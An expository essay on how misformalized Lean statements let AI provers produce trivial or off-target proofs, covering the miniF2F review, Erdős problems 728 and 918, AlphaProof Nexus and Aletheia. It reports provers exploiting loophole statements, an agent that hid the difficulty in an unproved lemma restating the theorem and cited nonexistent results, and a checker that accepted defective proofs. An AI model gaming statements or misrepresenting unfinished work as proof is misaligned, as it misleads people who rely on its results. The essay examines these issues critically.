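Lean can check only claims, so even a translator who gets every symbol right has to decide how to turn a question into a theorem. *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates competition problems into Lean, and compares three ways to turn their questions into theorems. The translator can write the answer into the statement, but then has to know it. The translator can instead leave the answer as a blank definition, but then the prover has to edit a file it was supposed to leave unchanged. Or the translator can claim only that an answer exists, but this claim can have a one-line proof.

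Take a yes-or-no question about some claim P. If the formal statement is "P or not P", the proof is the law of excluded middle, which is available in Lean for every P:

```
theorem yes_or_no (P : Prop) : P ∨ ¬P := Classical.em P
```

The proof is valid and uses only standard axioms, but it does not reveal which of the two holds. Hirtz and colleagues call this the "Polarity Cheat". A question of the form "find all" has a similar weakness, which they call the "Triviality Trap". A problem from the 1990 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all integers n > 1 such that n² divides 2ⁿ + 1. The answer is 3 alone, and proving it takes some work. Here is the question as an existence claim, with a complete proof:

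```
theorem find_all : ∃ S : Set ℕ, ∀ n, n ∈ S ↔ 1 < n ∧ n ^ 2 ∣ 2 ^ n + 1 :=
  ⟨{n | 1 < n ∧ n ^ 2 ∣ 2 ^ n + 1}, fun n => Iff.rfl⟩
```

The proof names the set of solutions as "the set of solutions". Nothing in the statement requires a list of its members.

To block such shortcuts, Hirtz and colleagues propose "type-theoretic locks", formulations that force the prover to construct an answer. Their system uses these where it can and a plain existence claim otherwise. Formal Conjectures now handles yes-or-no questions more simply. It states P itself, and a prover must choose whether to prove P or its negation. For other questions, the library uses a blank definition with a fixed type. The type matters because it can change the answer. If a file contains `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry` and the prover may replace the `sorry` with any number, both 0 and 1 are correct. Given a natural number, Lean interprets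 the whole equation in the natural numbers, where 1/2 rounds down to 0.

Writing the answer into the statement avoids these shortcuts, but the translating system may guess the answer. When Hirtz and colleagues gave problems without solutions to systems that translate in a single step, 70.9% of the outputs contained a guessed answer, compared with 2.7% for their own system. A wrong guess usually makes the statement false, and a refutation can expose it. If the guess is right, the prover only has to verify an answer that a human contestant would have had to find.

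### Simplified statements in miniF2F

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) showed how much such simplifications can inflate a prover's score. The paper reviewed all 488 problems of miniF2F, for years a standard benchmark for provers, which states competition problems in both English and Lean. For more than half of them, the two versions did not match. Many Lean statements were easier than the original problem because they left out part of the question, added a helpful assumption or covered only non-negative numbers where the original covered all real ones. Some multiple-choice questions had become theorems that stated the right choice. Another 16 statements were unprovable as written, for reasons such as a missing bracket or the wrong Mathlib function.

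The review corrected more than 300 Lean statements and produced two new versions of the benchmark. In the "simplified" version, the English and Lean texts match, but the statement may still include the answer. The "competition" version restores the difficulty of the original contests, so a prover has to find the answer too.

Ospanov and colleagues then tested pairs of programs, one to translate the English problem into Lean and one to prove the translated statement. They scored each pair twice, first counting every valid proof and then excluding proofs of "excessively simplified" statements, those whose goal had changed significantly. With the Kimina translator and two of the provers, the scores on the test problems were as follows.

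| Version of miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, all proofs | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, strict | Goedel-V2-7B, all proofs | Goedel-V2-7B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 40.2% | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Simplified | 63.5% | 60.2% | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Competition | 55.7% | 52.5% | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the original benchmark, more than a third of each prover's successes were proofs of a much easier problem. On the corrected versions, the difference between the two scores shrank to between three and five percentage points. The strict scores rose even though the problems were harder, because far fewer proofs were for the wrong problem.

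Automated checking of the translations did not reveal this. A language model judge approved 97.5% of the Lean statements that another translator, Herald, produced for the original test problems, while human reviewers accepted 62.7%.

The provers' success did not reveal it either. Nobody is surprised when a prover solves a school competition problem, so an easy proof did not prompt anyone to reread the statement. An easy proof is even less surprising now, because the best provers solve over 99% of miniF2F, according to *Formal Conjectures*. At that level, a prover is likely to solve a competition problem whether or not somebody has simplified it.

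## Erdős problems 728 and 918: when the informal text was wrong

A reviewer can find a misplaced bracket or a dropped condition by comparing the Lean code with the English problem. The comparison doesn't help when the English problem is itself wrong, because a faithful translation reproduces the mistake. Such errors are uncommon. Among the 291 fixed misformalizations, *Formal Conjectures* counts 15 reporting errors, introduced as problems were repeated, and one mathematical error in an original text, that of Erdős problem 728.

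### Problem 728: a lower bound without an upper bound

The problem concerns quotients of factorials. Erdős had proved that if n!/(a!b!) is an integer, then a + b exceeds n by at most a constant times log n. Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975) recall this result in *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)*. They then ask whether the quotient with a larger numerator, n!(a + b − n)!/(a!b!), can be an integer when a > εn, b > εn and a + b > n + c log n. They do not specify ε or c.

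The first Lean version, shown here with explanatory comments, required a solution for every positive choice of the two constants:

```
∀ (ε C : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) (hC : 0 < C), ∃ a b n : ℕ,
  0 < n ∧ ε * n < a ∧ ε * n < b ∧     -- neither number is too small
  a ! * b ! ∣ n ! * (a + b - n)! ∧    -- the quotient is an integer
  a + b > n + C * Real.log n          -- the sum is well above n
```

The translation is correct. The subtraction is harmless because the last line makes a + b larger than n. But the statement allows a and b to be far larger than n, which makes the question trivial.

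The simplest trick is to take b = n. Then a + b − n is a, so the divisibility condition is that a!n! divides n!a!, which is always true. The other conditions require a to exceed both εn and C log n, and ε to be less than 1. For instance, n = b = 10 and a = 1000 satisfy these conditions for ε = 0.1 and C = 5.

If ε is 1 or more, b = n fails, but n = 1 works for every ε and C. Since log 1 = 0, the conditions reduce to a > ε, b > ε and a + b > 1. Any integer m > ε satisfies them with a = m and b = m + 1, and the quotient is then (2m)!/(m!(m + 1)!). This is the m-th Catalan number, which is an integer because it counts the ways to arrange m pairs of brackets correctly. Erdős and colleagues mention, on the page before the question, that these quotients are well known to be integers.

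### The repaired statement

The correction in Formal Conjectures restricts ε to small values and adds an upper bound on a + b:

```
∀ᶠ ε : ℝ in 𝓝[>] 0, ∀ C > (0 : ℝ), ∀ C' > C, ∃ a b n : ℕ,
  0 < n ∧ ε * n < a ∧ ε * n < b ∧     -- as before
  a ! * b ! ∣ n ! * (a + b - n)! ∧    -- as before
  a + b > n + C * log n ∧             -- as before
  a + b < n + C' * log n              -- new upper bound
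```

The opening symbols mean "for all sufficiently small positive ε". The Catalan trick with n = 1 no longer works, because a + b would have to be both greater and less than 1.

The trick with b = n still works for some constants. Now a must lie between C log n and C′ log n and above εn. If C = 1 and C′ = 2, then n = b = 10 and a = 3 satisfy every condition as long as ε is below 0.3, since log 10 is about 2.3. A statement about this one pair of constants would still be trivial.

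The claim does not hold for *all* C and C′. For whole numbers n, log n/n is at most about 0.366, its value at n = 3. If C′ is less than 2.7ε, then C′ log n is below εn for every n, so no value of a is possible. If C′ is larger, a value is possible only for finitely many n, because εn eventually outgrows C′ log n. We can then move C′ so close to C that, for each of these n, no whole number lies strictly between C log n and C′ log n.

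For any limit N, a narrow enough gap between C and C′ also rules out every solution with n up to N. A proof covering all pairs of constants therefore needs solutions with arbitrarily large n, where a and b are both large fractions of n while a + b exceeds n by only a multiple of log n.

This depends on the order of the quantifiers. If ε could be chosen after C and C′, the statement would be trivial again, because one could pick n large enough that some whole number a lies between C log n and C′ log n, set b = n, and then choose ε smaller than a/n. The English version in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* opens with "Let ε be sufficiently small and C, C′ > 0", which can be read either way, but the Lean code fixes ε first.

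The 1975 paper already answers the problem for small constants. It notes that, for some c > 0 and almost all n, (2n)! is divisible by n! times the factorial of n + c log n (rounded down). The additional factorial in the problem can only make divisibility easier. So the new part of the repaired problem is the case of large C, past the limit Erdős proved for n!/(a!b!).

### Two proofs in three days

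On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof of problem 728. GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, had written an informal argument, and Aristotle had turned it into a Lean proof. The argument contained minor errors, which Aristotle fixed, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*.

But nobody was sure which problem Barreto had solved. As Sothanaphan (2026) recounts in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, the wording on erdosproblems.com was still vague, and the proof settled one version of the problem. Participants in the site's forum discussed what Erdős had probably intended and agreed to treat the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had identified as the intended one. The answer was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof.

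Some participants briefly believed that the second proof used a human observation. After Barreto cleared this up, they accepted problem 728 as the first Erdős problem that AI had fully resolved on its own. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on problem 124, used it again to simplify the Lean proof, and Sothanaphan wrote up the result in ordinary mathematical prose with help from ChatGPT.

For every pair C < C′ and every ε below 1/2, the theorem gives infinitely many solutions with a and b below (1 − ε)n, which rules out b = n.

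The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, where k is close to c log m for some c between C and C′. The problem then becomes whether (m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m). For example, m = 6 and k = 2 give a = 8, b = 6 and n = 12. Here 12!/(8!6!) is 16.5, but multiplying by the extra factor 2! gives 33, which equals (12 choose 6)/(8 choose 2), or 924/28.

One proves such a divisibility by comparing how often each prime p divides the two sides. By Kummer's theorem, the exponent of p in (2m choose m) is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For m = 6, the base-2 sum 110 + 110 produces two carries, so 2² divides (12 choose 6) = 924. The base-7 sum 6 + 6 produces one carry, so 7 also divides 924, and therefore 28 does too.

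The exponent of p in (m + k choose k) is at most the largest exponent of p in any of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k, because the k! in the denominator cancels the rest. So it is enough to find an m that produces, for every prime p, at least as many carries as that largest exponent.

Every m works for the primes above 2k. If pᴶ divides m + i for some i up to k, then m lies just below a multiple of pᴶ, so its last J digits in base p are all more than half of p, and each one causes a carry. For the smaller primes, Sothanaphan's account uses a counting argument over all m between M and 2M. A typical m has roughly log M/log p digits in base p, and on average at least a third of them are large enough to cause a carry. The number of carries is then far larger than the exponent of p in any of the k numbers after m, unless one of those numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of p. The fraction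 of m that fail for at least one small prime tends to 0 as M grows, so for large M some m works for all primes at once.

These are standard tools, but the proof is nothing like the two-line tricks that settle the first Lean version. After seeing it, the number theorist Carl Pomerance wrote a note deriving a similar result by extending his own earlier paper. Tao still credited the AI-generated solution as the first to address the problem explicitly, and attributed this partly to the original formulation, which had allowed unwanted trivial solutions. The problem was 50 years old, but Tao had noted in an earlier post that a version in the intended spirit had existed for only a few months, which helped explain why the literature contained no solution.

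### Problem 918: a missing "at most"

No one has found a correct version of problem 728 in print, but problem 918 had one. Like problem 944, problem 918 is about the chromatic number, the number of colours a graph needs, but here both the graph and this number can be infinite. The three smallest infinite sizes are ℵ₀ (the size of the natural numbers), ℵ₁ and ℵ₂.

Erdős and Hajnal, in *On Chromatic Number of Infinite Graphs*, published in 1968, asked for a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which any ℵ₁ vertices span a subgraph with chromatic number *at most* ℵ₀. Such a graph would need ℵ₂ colours, although countably many would be enough for every smaller part of it. A year later, Erdős, in *Problems and Results in Chromatic Graph Theory*, repeated the question and wrote that each of these subgraphs "has chromatic number ℵ₀". A draft for Formal Conjectures followed the later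 wording:

```
-- before
∀ (W : Set V) (_ : #W = ℵ_ 1), (G.induce W).chromaticCardinal = ℵ_ 0
-- after
∀ (W : Set V) (_ : #W = ℵ_ 1), (G.induce W).chromaticCardinal ≤ ℵ_ 0
```

With the equals sign, no such graph exists. This is obvious if a subgraph may omit edges as well as vertices, because a subgraph with ℵ₁ vertices and no edges needs only one colour. Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #918* records that louisd, a commenter on the Erdős website, pointed this out.

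The Lean draft used induced subgraphs, which keep every edge between the chosen vertices, so this argument did not apply. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, found a trivial solution anyway. *Formal Conjectures* does not print it, but a short argument suffices. Whenever countably many colours suffice for a set of ℵ₁ vertices, some colour appears on ℵ₁ of them, because a countable union of countable sets is countable. No edges join vertices of the same colour, so these ℵ₁ vertices span a subgraph with chromatic number 1 instead of ℵ₀.

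Erdős also asked whether there is a graph with ℵ_{ω+1} vertices and chromatic number ℵ₁ in which every subgraph on ℵ_ω vertices again has chromatic number ℵ₀. Here ℵ_ω is the limit of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂, …, and ℵ_{ω+1} is the next size after it. The proof that no such graph exists is even shorter. In any colouring of the whole graph with ℵ₁ colours, some colour must appear on ℵ_{ω+1} vertices, and any ℵ_ω of those form a subgraph without edges, which has chromatic number 1.

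Restoring "at most" removes both shortcuts, because a part that needs only one colour no longer violates the condition. It also no longer matters which kind of subgraph is meant, since deleting edges never increases the number of colours needed.

We can be fairly confident the omission was a slip. The 1969 paper takes the question from the 1968 one, and on the next page Erdős writes "less than or equal to" in a closely related result. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 918* calls the equals sign a likely typo. Comparing two papers is enough to find the intended statement, as it was for problem 124, where Erdős omitted a hypothesis.

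The papers also differ in whether they assume the generalized continuum hypothesis, an axiom about the sizes of infinite sets that Lean's standard axioms do not imply. The 1968 question assumes it, but the 1969 wording and the corrected Lean statement do not, a difference that has attracted less attention. Unlike the missing "at most", this omission does not lead to an obvious trivial proof, so a prover's output would not have prompted the maintainers to look for it.

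### Problems 128 and 978: what specialists leave out

The kind of subgraph did matter in problem 128, which asks whether a graph on n vertices must contain a triangle if every induced subgraph on at least n/2 vertices has more than n²/50 edges. The website omitted the word "induced". Every graph has a subgraph with the same vertices and no edges, so no graph satisfied the hypothesis and the statement was vacuous. *Formal Conjectures* classifies this as an implicit convention but adds that it could equally be a reporting error, because Erdős's 1993 paper says "induced subgraph".

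Problem 978 took several attempts to repair. Let f be a polynomial of degree k with integer coefficients that does not factor. Are there infinitely many n for which no prime p has p^(k−2) dividing f(n)? An earlier wording required that k > 2, that k not be a power of 2, and that the leading coefficient be positive, according to *Problem #978* from Open-access mathematical research insights. Under these conditions the answer is no, for two reasons.

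One case is degree 3. Then k − 2 = 1, so no prime may divide f(n), and f(n) must be 1 or −1. A polynomial of degree 3 takes these values at most six times.

The other reason is that a fixed power of a prime may divide every value. Consider

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8,

which has degree 5. It does not factor, since modulo 5 it becomes n⁵ − n + 3, which is irreducible. But a product of five consecutive integers is always divisible by 8, so 2³ divides every value of f. Here k − 2 is 3, so no n has the required property.

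The condition that k is not a power of 2 probably came from the companion question about p^(k−1), where it guarantees that no such prime power divides every value of f. The example shows that the condition does not guarantee this for p^(k−2).

The refined question requires k > 3, keeps the exclusion of powers of 2, and adds the condition that, for every prime p, some value of f is not divisible by p^(k−2). Google DeepMind's Lean version still allowed degree 3 in March 2026, but by May it also required a degree above 3.

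The refinement may exclude too much. The earlier wording included, "in particular", the question of whether n⁴ + 2 takes infinitely many values that no square greater than 1 divides. Its degree is 4, a power of 2, so neither the earlier general question nor the refined one covers it. Yet this polynomial has no fixed divisor, since its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3. The example therefore has to be a separate question, although it was evidently meant as a special case.

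### Did anyone answer Erdős's question?

Someone who reads the 1975 text of problem 728 literally can say that the answer is yes, and that a competent student could have found it. The question was whether something *can* happen, and the Catalan numbers are an example. On this view, later readers who add an upper bound are posing a new problem. Their problem may be better, but the result should then be credited as an answer to that problem. There is also a practical reason to insist on the text, because a community that may decide what a problem means after seeing a proof can count almost any proof as a success or a failure.

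The opposite view is that the authors cannot have meant a question this easy to answer. Tao calls the problem "misformulated", and Google DeepMind writes that the January result appears to answer it "in the spirit it was intended". The strongest evidence is in the 1975 paper. Its authors knew that the Catalan quotients are integers and had just discussed a limit of order log n, so they would hardly have gone on to pose an open question that the Catalan numbers answer. Thomas Bloom had weaker evidence for problem 124, where the paper does not mention the easy argument.

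The second view seems right to reject one reading of the problem, but it doesn't establish what the authors meant. The bound n + C′ log n is one way to exclude the trivial examples. Sothanaphan describes the problem as finding how large a + b − n can be, and excludes the trivial examples by keeping a and b below (1 − ε)n. The two descriptions lead to different standards for a complete solution. Tao observed that the argument from January still works when a + b − n is as large as exp(c√(log n)) for a small constant c, which is far larger than any multiple of log n. The theorem of 6 January is therefore only a step towards finding the largest possible a + b − n.

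Erdős died in 1996, so the forum's participants and the library's reviewers decide what he meant, openly and with the old papers at hand. In January they changed their reading after seeing a proof, but the new reading made the prover's task harder, which is some reassurance that they were not adjusting the problem to fit the solution.

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures report corrections to the Erdős website, whose maintainer regularly adjusts the informal problems in response. A Lean statement that matches the website's text when someone writes it may therefore not match a few months later. The library's contributors encourage keeping several formal versions of an ambiguous problem. For problem 918, the library has one version for induced subgraphs and another for all subgraphs.

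## AlphaProof Nexus and Aletheia: what large runs on open problems turned up

The faulty statements described so far were found one at a time, often after somebody had announced a success. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao complained that "Successes are announced and failures are not". Announcements alone therefore cannot show how often a prover solves a problem, or how often the problem it solves is the wrong one. Two Google DeepMind projects, however, published how many problems they tried. One ran a prover on every Erdős problem in the Formal Conjectures library. The other gave 700 open Erdős problems to a system that works in ordinary language, and most of its correct answers were to questions Erdős had not meant to ask.

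### AlphaProof Nexus: 353 statements, nine solved

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a framework in which language models write Lean proofs. The user supplies a file containing the theorem, a `sorry` in place of the proof, and markers around the parts the agent may change. For a yes-or-no question, the agent may also change the answer, so it can settle the problem either way.

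The agent works in episodes. In each one, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. It can leave gaps and pass them to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a refutation or a report of failure. A refutation shows that one of the model's intermediate claims was false. A cheaper model ranks the unfinished attempts, seven at a time, by how promising they look, and later episodes mostly start from the best ones. Once no gaps remain, SafeVerify, which has the same purpose as Comparator, checks the finished proof.

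In early February 2026 the library contained 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the agent on all of them, with a limit of 3,000 episodes per statement. It settled nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement captured the original conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements come from only seven problems. Two of the statements are parts of problem 12, and one follows from the other.

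Some of the nine proofs are short even though the statements passed the check. One concerns a variant of problem 138, from 1981. W(k) is the smallest N such that every colouring of 1, …, N with two colours contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour, and the question is whether W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without limit. The agent proved that the difference is at least k. The proof starts with a colouring of the first W(k) − 1 numbers that has no k equally spaced numbers of one colour. It then adds k more numbers, coloured one at a time so that no k + 1 equally spaced numbers share a colour. This can fail only at a number n that would extend both a red progression of k numbers with spacing r and a blue one with spacing b. Each progression already contains one of the newly coloured numbers, so r and b are less than k. But then n − rb is in both progressions and would have to be both red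 and blue, which is impossible.

How easy a problem looks also depends on the prover. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, and a simpler version of the agent also solved none with smaller language models. That version solved all nine with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the failed attempts the team examined, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem, and left that lemma unproved. Sometimes it relied on supposedly known results that don't exist. In an ordinary-language proof, a reader could have mistaken either for a surprisingly short solution, but Lean treats both as unfinished.

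Tsoukalas and colleagues report the run's success rate and say that the agent exposed several misformalizations, but they give no total for these. Google DeepMind also routinely runs AlphaProof on the library's statements, which may have removed the easiest errors before this run.

### Problem 125: what "positive density" means

Tsoukalas and colleagues name two misformalized Erdős problems, 125 and 741(i), and both depend on the word "density". The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of the numbers up to N that belong to the set. If the fraction keeps swinging between, say, 1/3 and 2/3, the set has no natural density, but it still has a lower density of 1/3 and an upper density of 2/3.

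Problem 125, from the same 1996 paper as problem 124, concerns the sums of a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. These bases fail the inequality in problem 124, because 1/2 + 1/3 is only 5/6, so infinitely many integers are not such sums. The question is whether the sums still have positive density. This was plausible because the number of pairs to add grows faster than the number of integers they could produce. In *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4*, Hasler and Melfi (2024) describe the conjecture as one about "positive asymptotic density", another name for natural density. They showed that at least about x^0.9777 of the integers up to x are such sums, and that the lower density is at most about 0.696.

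The agent found that the answer is no if "density" means natural density. This left open whether the sums become rare or their share keeps fluctuating. The amended question asks whether the *lower* density is positive, and the agent proved that the answer is again no.

The proof relies on powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal, such as 243 and 256. The powers of 3 and 4 below 243 add up to 206, so no sum lies between 206 and 243. Similar gaps appear inside larger ranges. If 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ are both close to some large M, we can split each number into its high digits and its last k or m digits. The high digits contribute roughly M times a smaller element of the set. The low digits contribute at most about M/2 in base 3 and M/3 in base 4, so their sum can take only about 5M/6 values instead of M. If 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ are close enough, the fraction of numbers up to MN that belong to the set is therefore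 at most about 5/6 of the fraction up to N. Such pairs always exist because log 4/log 3 is irrational. Repeating the step brings the fraction as close to 0 as we like.

A single step is enough to rule out a positive natural density, because a fraction approaching a positive limit could not keep falling by a sixth between one large number and a larger one. So the amended question was only slightly harder than the first, at least with this method. The proof does not settle whether the *upper* density is positive.

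Bloom's website also gave a more general conjecture, meant to apply when the values of log 2/log n for the chosen bases n add up to more than 1. For 3 and 4, they add up to about 1.13. But in a January 2026 copy kept by primereboot, every term uses the largest base instead of its own, the same mistake that cameronfreer found in problem 124. This makes the total for 3 and 4 exactly 1, so the conjecture as displayed did not cover the problem it was meant to generalize.

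The intended version is also false. Melfi gave the counterexample 3, 9 and 81. The powers of these numbers overlap so much that the sums of powers below 81ⁿ take at most 48ⁿ different values. Melfi suggested requiring that no two bases have a common factor greater than 1. Since 3 and 4 meet this requirement, the agent's proof refutes the repaired conjecture too, for both natural and lower density.

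### Problem 741: opposite answers to two readings

In problem 125 the answer stayed the same when the reading changed, but in problem 741 it did not. The first part of the problem starts with a set A for which A + A, the set of all sums of two elements of A, has positive density. Can one always divide A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density? In slightly simplified notation, the Lean version in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741* reads

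```
∀ A : Set ℕ, (A + A).HasPosDensity →
  ∃ A₁ A₂ : Set ℕ, A = A₁ ∪ A₂ ∧ Disjoint A₁ A₂ ∧
    (A₁ + A₁).HasPosDensity ∧ (A₂ + A₂).HasPosDensity
```

Here `HasPosDensity` means that the natural density exists and is positive. The translation is literal, but it requires the sums from each part to have a natural density. The agent disproved the formal statement.

A small change to a set that the agent constructed for the second part of the problem gives a counterexample. Let P run through 100, 100², 100³, .... Start with all natural numbers and, for each P, delete everything from 5.5P to 12P except 10P. Call the remaining set A. Every natural number is still a sum of two numbers in A, so A + A has density 1. But any sum between 11P and 12P must use 10P, because the larger term must be at least 5.5P. However we divide A in two, one part lacks 10P for infinitely many P. For each of those P, the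 sums from that part skip everything between 11P and 12P, so the set of sums cannot have positive natural density.

Bloom then observed that Erdős probably meant positive *upper* density. The agent proved that the answer is yes under this reading. Its proof cuts the number line at rapidly growing points and assigns the elements of A in successive stretches alternately to A₁ and A₂. If A itself has positive upper density, A₁ contains a substantial share of all numbers up to the end of each of its stretches, and adding one fixed element of A₁ to the others gives about as many sums. If A has upper density 0, its elements are so sparse that few sums up to the end of an A₁ stretch can involve an element from before that stretch, so almost all of them come from A₁ alone. The same reasoning applies to A₂ at the end of its own stretches. Alternating is enough because upper density only requires a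 high share infinitely often.

Taking turns does not work for lower density. At the end of a stretch that belongs to A₂, all sums from A₁ are much smaller than the numbers reached, so they make up almost none of the numbers up to that point. The same holds with A₁ and A₂ swapped, so the sums from each part have lower density 0. In their paper for the research organization Epoch AI, Adamczewski and Bloom list the lower-density reading as still open, and Google DeepMind has added it to the library as a separate statement.

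| Is the relevant density positive, or can it be? | Problem 125 | Problem 741(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural density | No | No, not always |
| Lower density | No | Open |
| Upper density | Not settled by the agent's proof | Yes, always |

An announcement that AI had disproved the conjecture in problem 741(i) would have been correct for the formal statement, but the version Erdős probably meant is true. Refuting the formal statement was not absurdly easy, since the counterexample takes some thought, and a reviewer comparing the Lean code with the English text would have found "positive density" in both. The refutation was useful because it made people ask which kind of density Erdős meant.

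The second part of the problem had no such ambiguity. It asks for a set A whose pairwise sums include all sufficiently large integers, but which cannot be divided into two parts without the sums from at least one part leaving arbitrarily long gaps. According to primereboot's *Problem #741*, Erdős thought he could construct such a set but "could never quite finish the proof". The agent's set is like the one above, except that only a stretch of length k depends on the k-th isolated number. All the versions of the agent that the team compared solved this part for less than $25 on average, making it the cheapest of the nine, although the experts had accepted its statement as faithful.

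### Green's problem 57: real or complex values

Researchers have to reconstruct what Erdős intended, but they could ask Ben Green, a mathematician who keeps a well-known list of 100 open problems. Problem 57 on that list is whether two spaces of functions with a certain quadratic structure are the same, where the functions assign a number to each element of a commutative group. The agent solved the problem for real-valued functions, and Green then told the team that he had intended the complex-valued version.

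The agent could not immediately solve that version. A numerical search using floating-point arithmetic then suggested a counterexample, made up of the group with three elements and a linear measurement that should distinguish the two spaces. Rounding errors can make such a search give a wrong answer, so the team stated in Lean that this example disproves the conjecture, and the agent proved it, which shows that the two spaces are different.

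The first result was a valid theorem about a related but different problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues do not suggest that its proof was suspiciously easy. Green's reply established which problem was meant.

### The OEIS run and its test lemmas

Human contributors had written the 353 Erdős statements. For a second run, Tsoukalas and colleagues used machine translations, which are more likely to contain errors. They started with 2,649 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). They used Gemini to pick 500 that seemed interesting but not famous, and a Gemini-based agent to translate them into Lean. A software upgrade made eight unusable, leaving 492.

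As a guard against misformalization, the agent had to prove "test lemmas" before it could attempt a conjecture. These state that the formal definition of the sequence produces the first few terms listed in the encyclopedia. For example, one sequence counts the nonempty subsets of {1, …, n} whose average is a whole number, and begins 1, 2, 5, 8. Suppose the translator requires a subset's size to divide the sum of its elements, but forgets the word "nonempty". The empty set then counts too, because 0 divides 0, so every term is too large by one and the agent could not prove that the first term is 1.

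Test lemmas check the sequence but not the claim about it. Another conjecture that the agent proved concerns a sequence of determinants that begins 1, 48, 161856. It says that if A(x) is the power series with these coefficients, then the eighth root of A(x/3) has only whole-number coefficients. A translator who wrote A(x) instead of A(x/3) would still pass every test lemma, but the claim would be weaker. It would follow from the original by replacing x with 3x, which keeps whole-number coefficients whole. It would also be easier to prove, because the agent's proof has to show that 3ⁿ divides the n-th determinant, and the weaker claim does not need this step.

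The run produced 44 proofs of conjectures that, according to a manual review, were correctly formalized and previously unproved. This wording leaves open whether the reviewers discarded other proofs. Adamczewski (2026) reports in *OEIS Open* that a human reviewed all 44 conjectures the agent had resolved and found no misformalizations. This is encouraging because faulty statements tend to be easier, so they should be overrepresented among the solved ones. The review is less informative about errors that make a statement harder.

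Adamczewski turned the 492 statements into a benchmark for general-purpose language models, without checking them again. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147. People had reviewed only 44 of the statements, so at least 103 of those it resolved were unreviewed. Adamczewski thinks the risk of misformalization is relatively low for integer sequences, which mostly involve elementary operations, but still thinks it likely that some of the statements are wrong and that these are easier to resolve.

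Adamczewski argues that such errors are unlikely to favour one model strongly over another, so the benchmark can still be used to compare models. This seems reasonable, but if faulty statements are easier, the 30% that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved still overstates the share of intended conjectures it resolved, by an unknown amount. The choice of checker also affected the score. SafeVerify had accepted proofs of five statements with what Adamczewski calls "an unusual defect", but Comparator rejected those proofs. Comparator also accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources, so the total fell only from 147 to 144.

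The cost of a proof would be a poor way to find the faulty statements in this collection. The models that Adamczewski tested on the full set cost only $6 to $10 on average for each conjecture they resolved. Most of the conjectures have probably received little attention, and for 47% of them the sequence's entry lists no links or references, so a cheap proof would be unsurprising even if the translation were perfect.

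### Aletheia: 63 correct answers, 13 to the intended question

An agent that works in ordinary language needs no Lean statement, but it has to interpret each problem itself. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 test of such an agent, Aletheia, on the 700 problems then marked open on the Erdős website. Aletheia, whose built-in verifier also works in ordinary language, returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians then graded them.

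| Result of the grading | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) did not address the problem Erdős had meant. Many of those 50 were trivial, but not all. Eight of the other 13 were for problems that already had solutions in the literature, and the remaining five seemed new.

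Feng and colleagues attribute most of the misunderstandings to definitions. The website explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia, which often used another legitimate meaning of a technical term. For example, "convolution" can mean combining two functions over all pairs of numbers with a given sum, or over all pairs with a given product. Other problems were too easy because the website, or Erdős, had miscopied or omitted something.

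The 79% figure is therefore partly a result of how the team set up the run. Supplying the website's definitions would probably have prevented many of the 50 cases. In Lean, someone has to choose the definitions before the prover starts, so the prover cannot pick the wrong kind of convolution, although the person who writes the statement can. The figure should not be applied to formal statements, but it does show that a correct solution can easily solve a different problem from the open one it was meant to solve.

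The longest step was checking whether the answers addressed the intended problems and whether they were already in the literature. Problem 75 illustrates the difficulty. The problem is to find a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours but in which, for every ε > 0, any large enough finite number n of vertices include more than n^(1−ε) with no edges between them. Aletheia's answer used a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020, which implies that a graph can need ℵ₁ colours even if the number needed for n of its vertices grows extremely slowly with n. If c colours suffice for n vertices, at least n/c of them share a colour and so have no edges between them.

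The answer was correct, and the website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But that paper left out the condition, stated in two other papers, that the graph must also have only ℵ₁ vertices.

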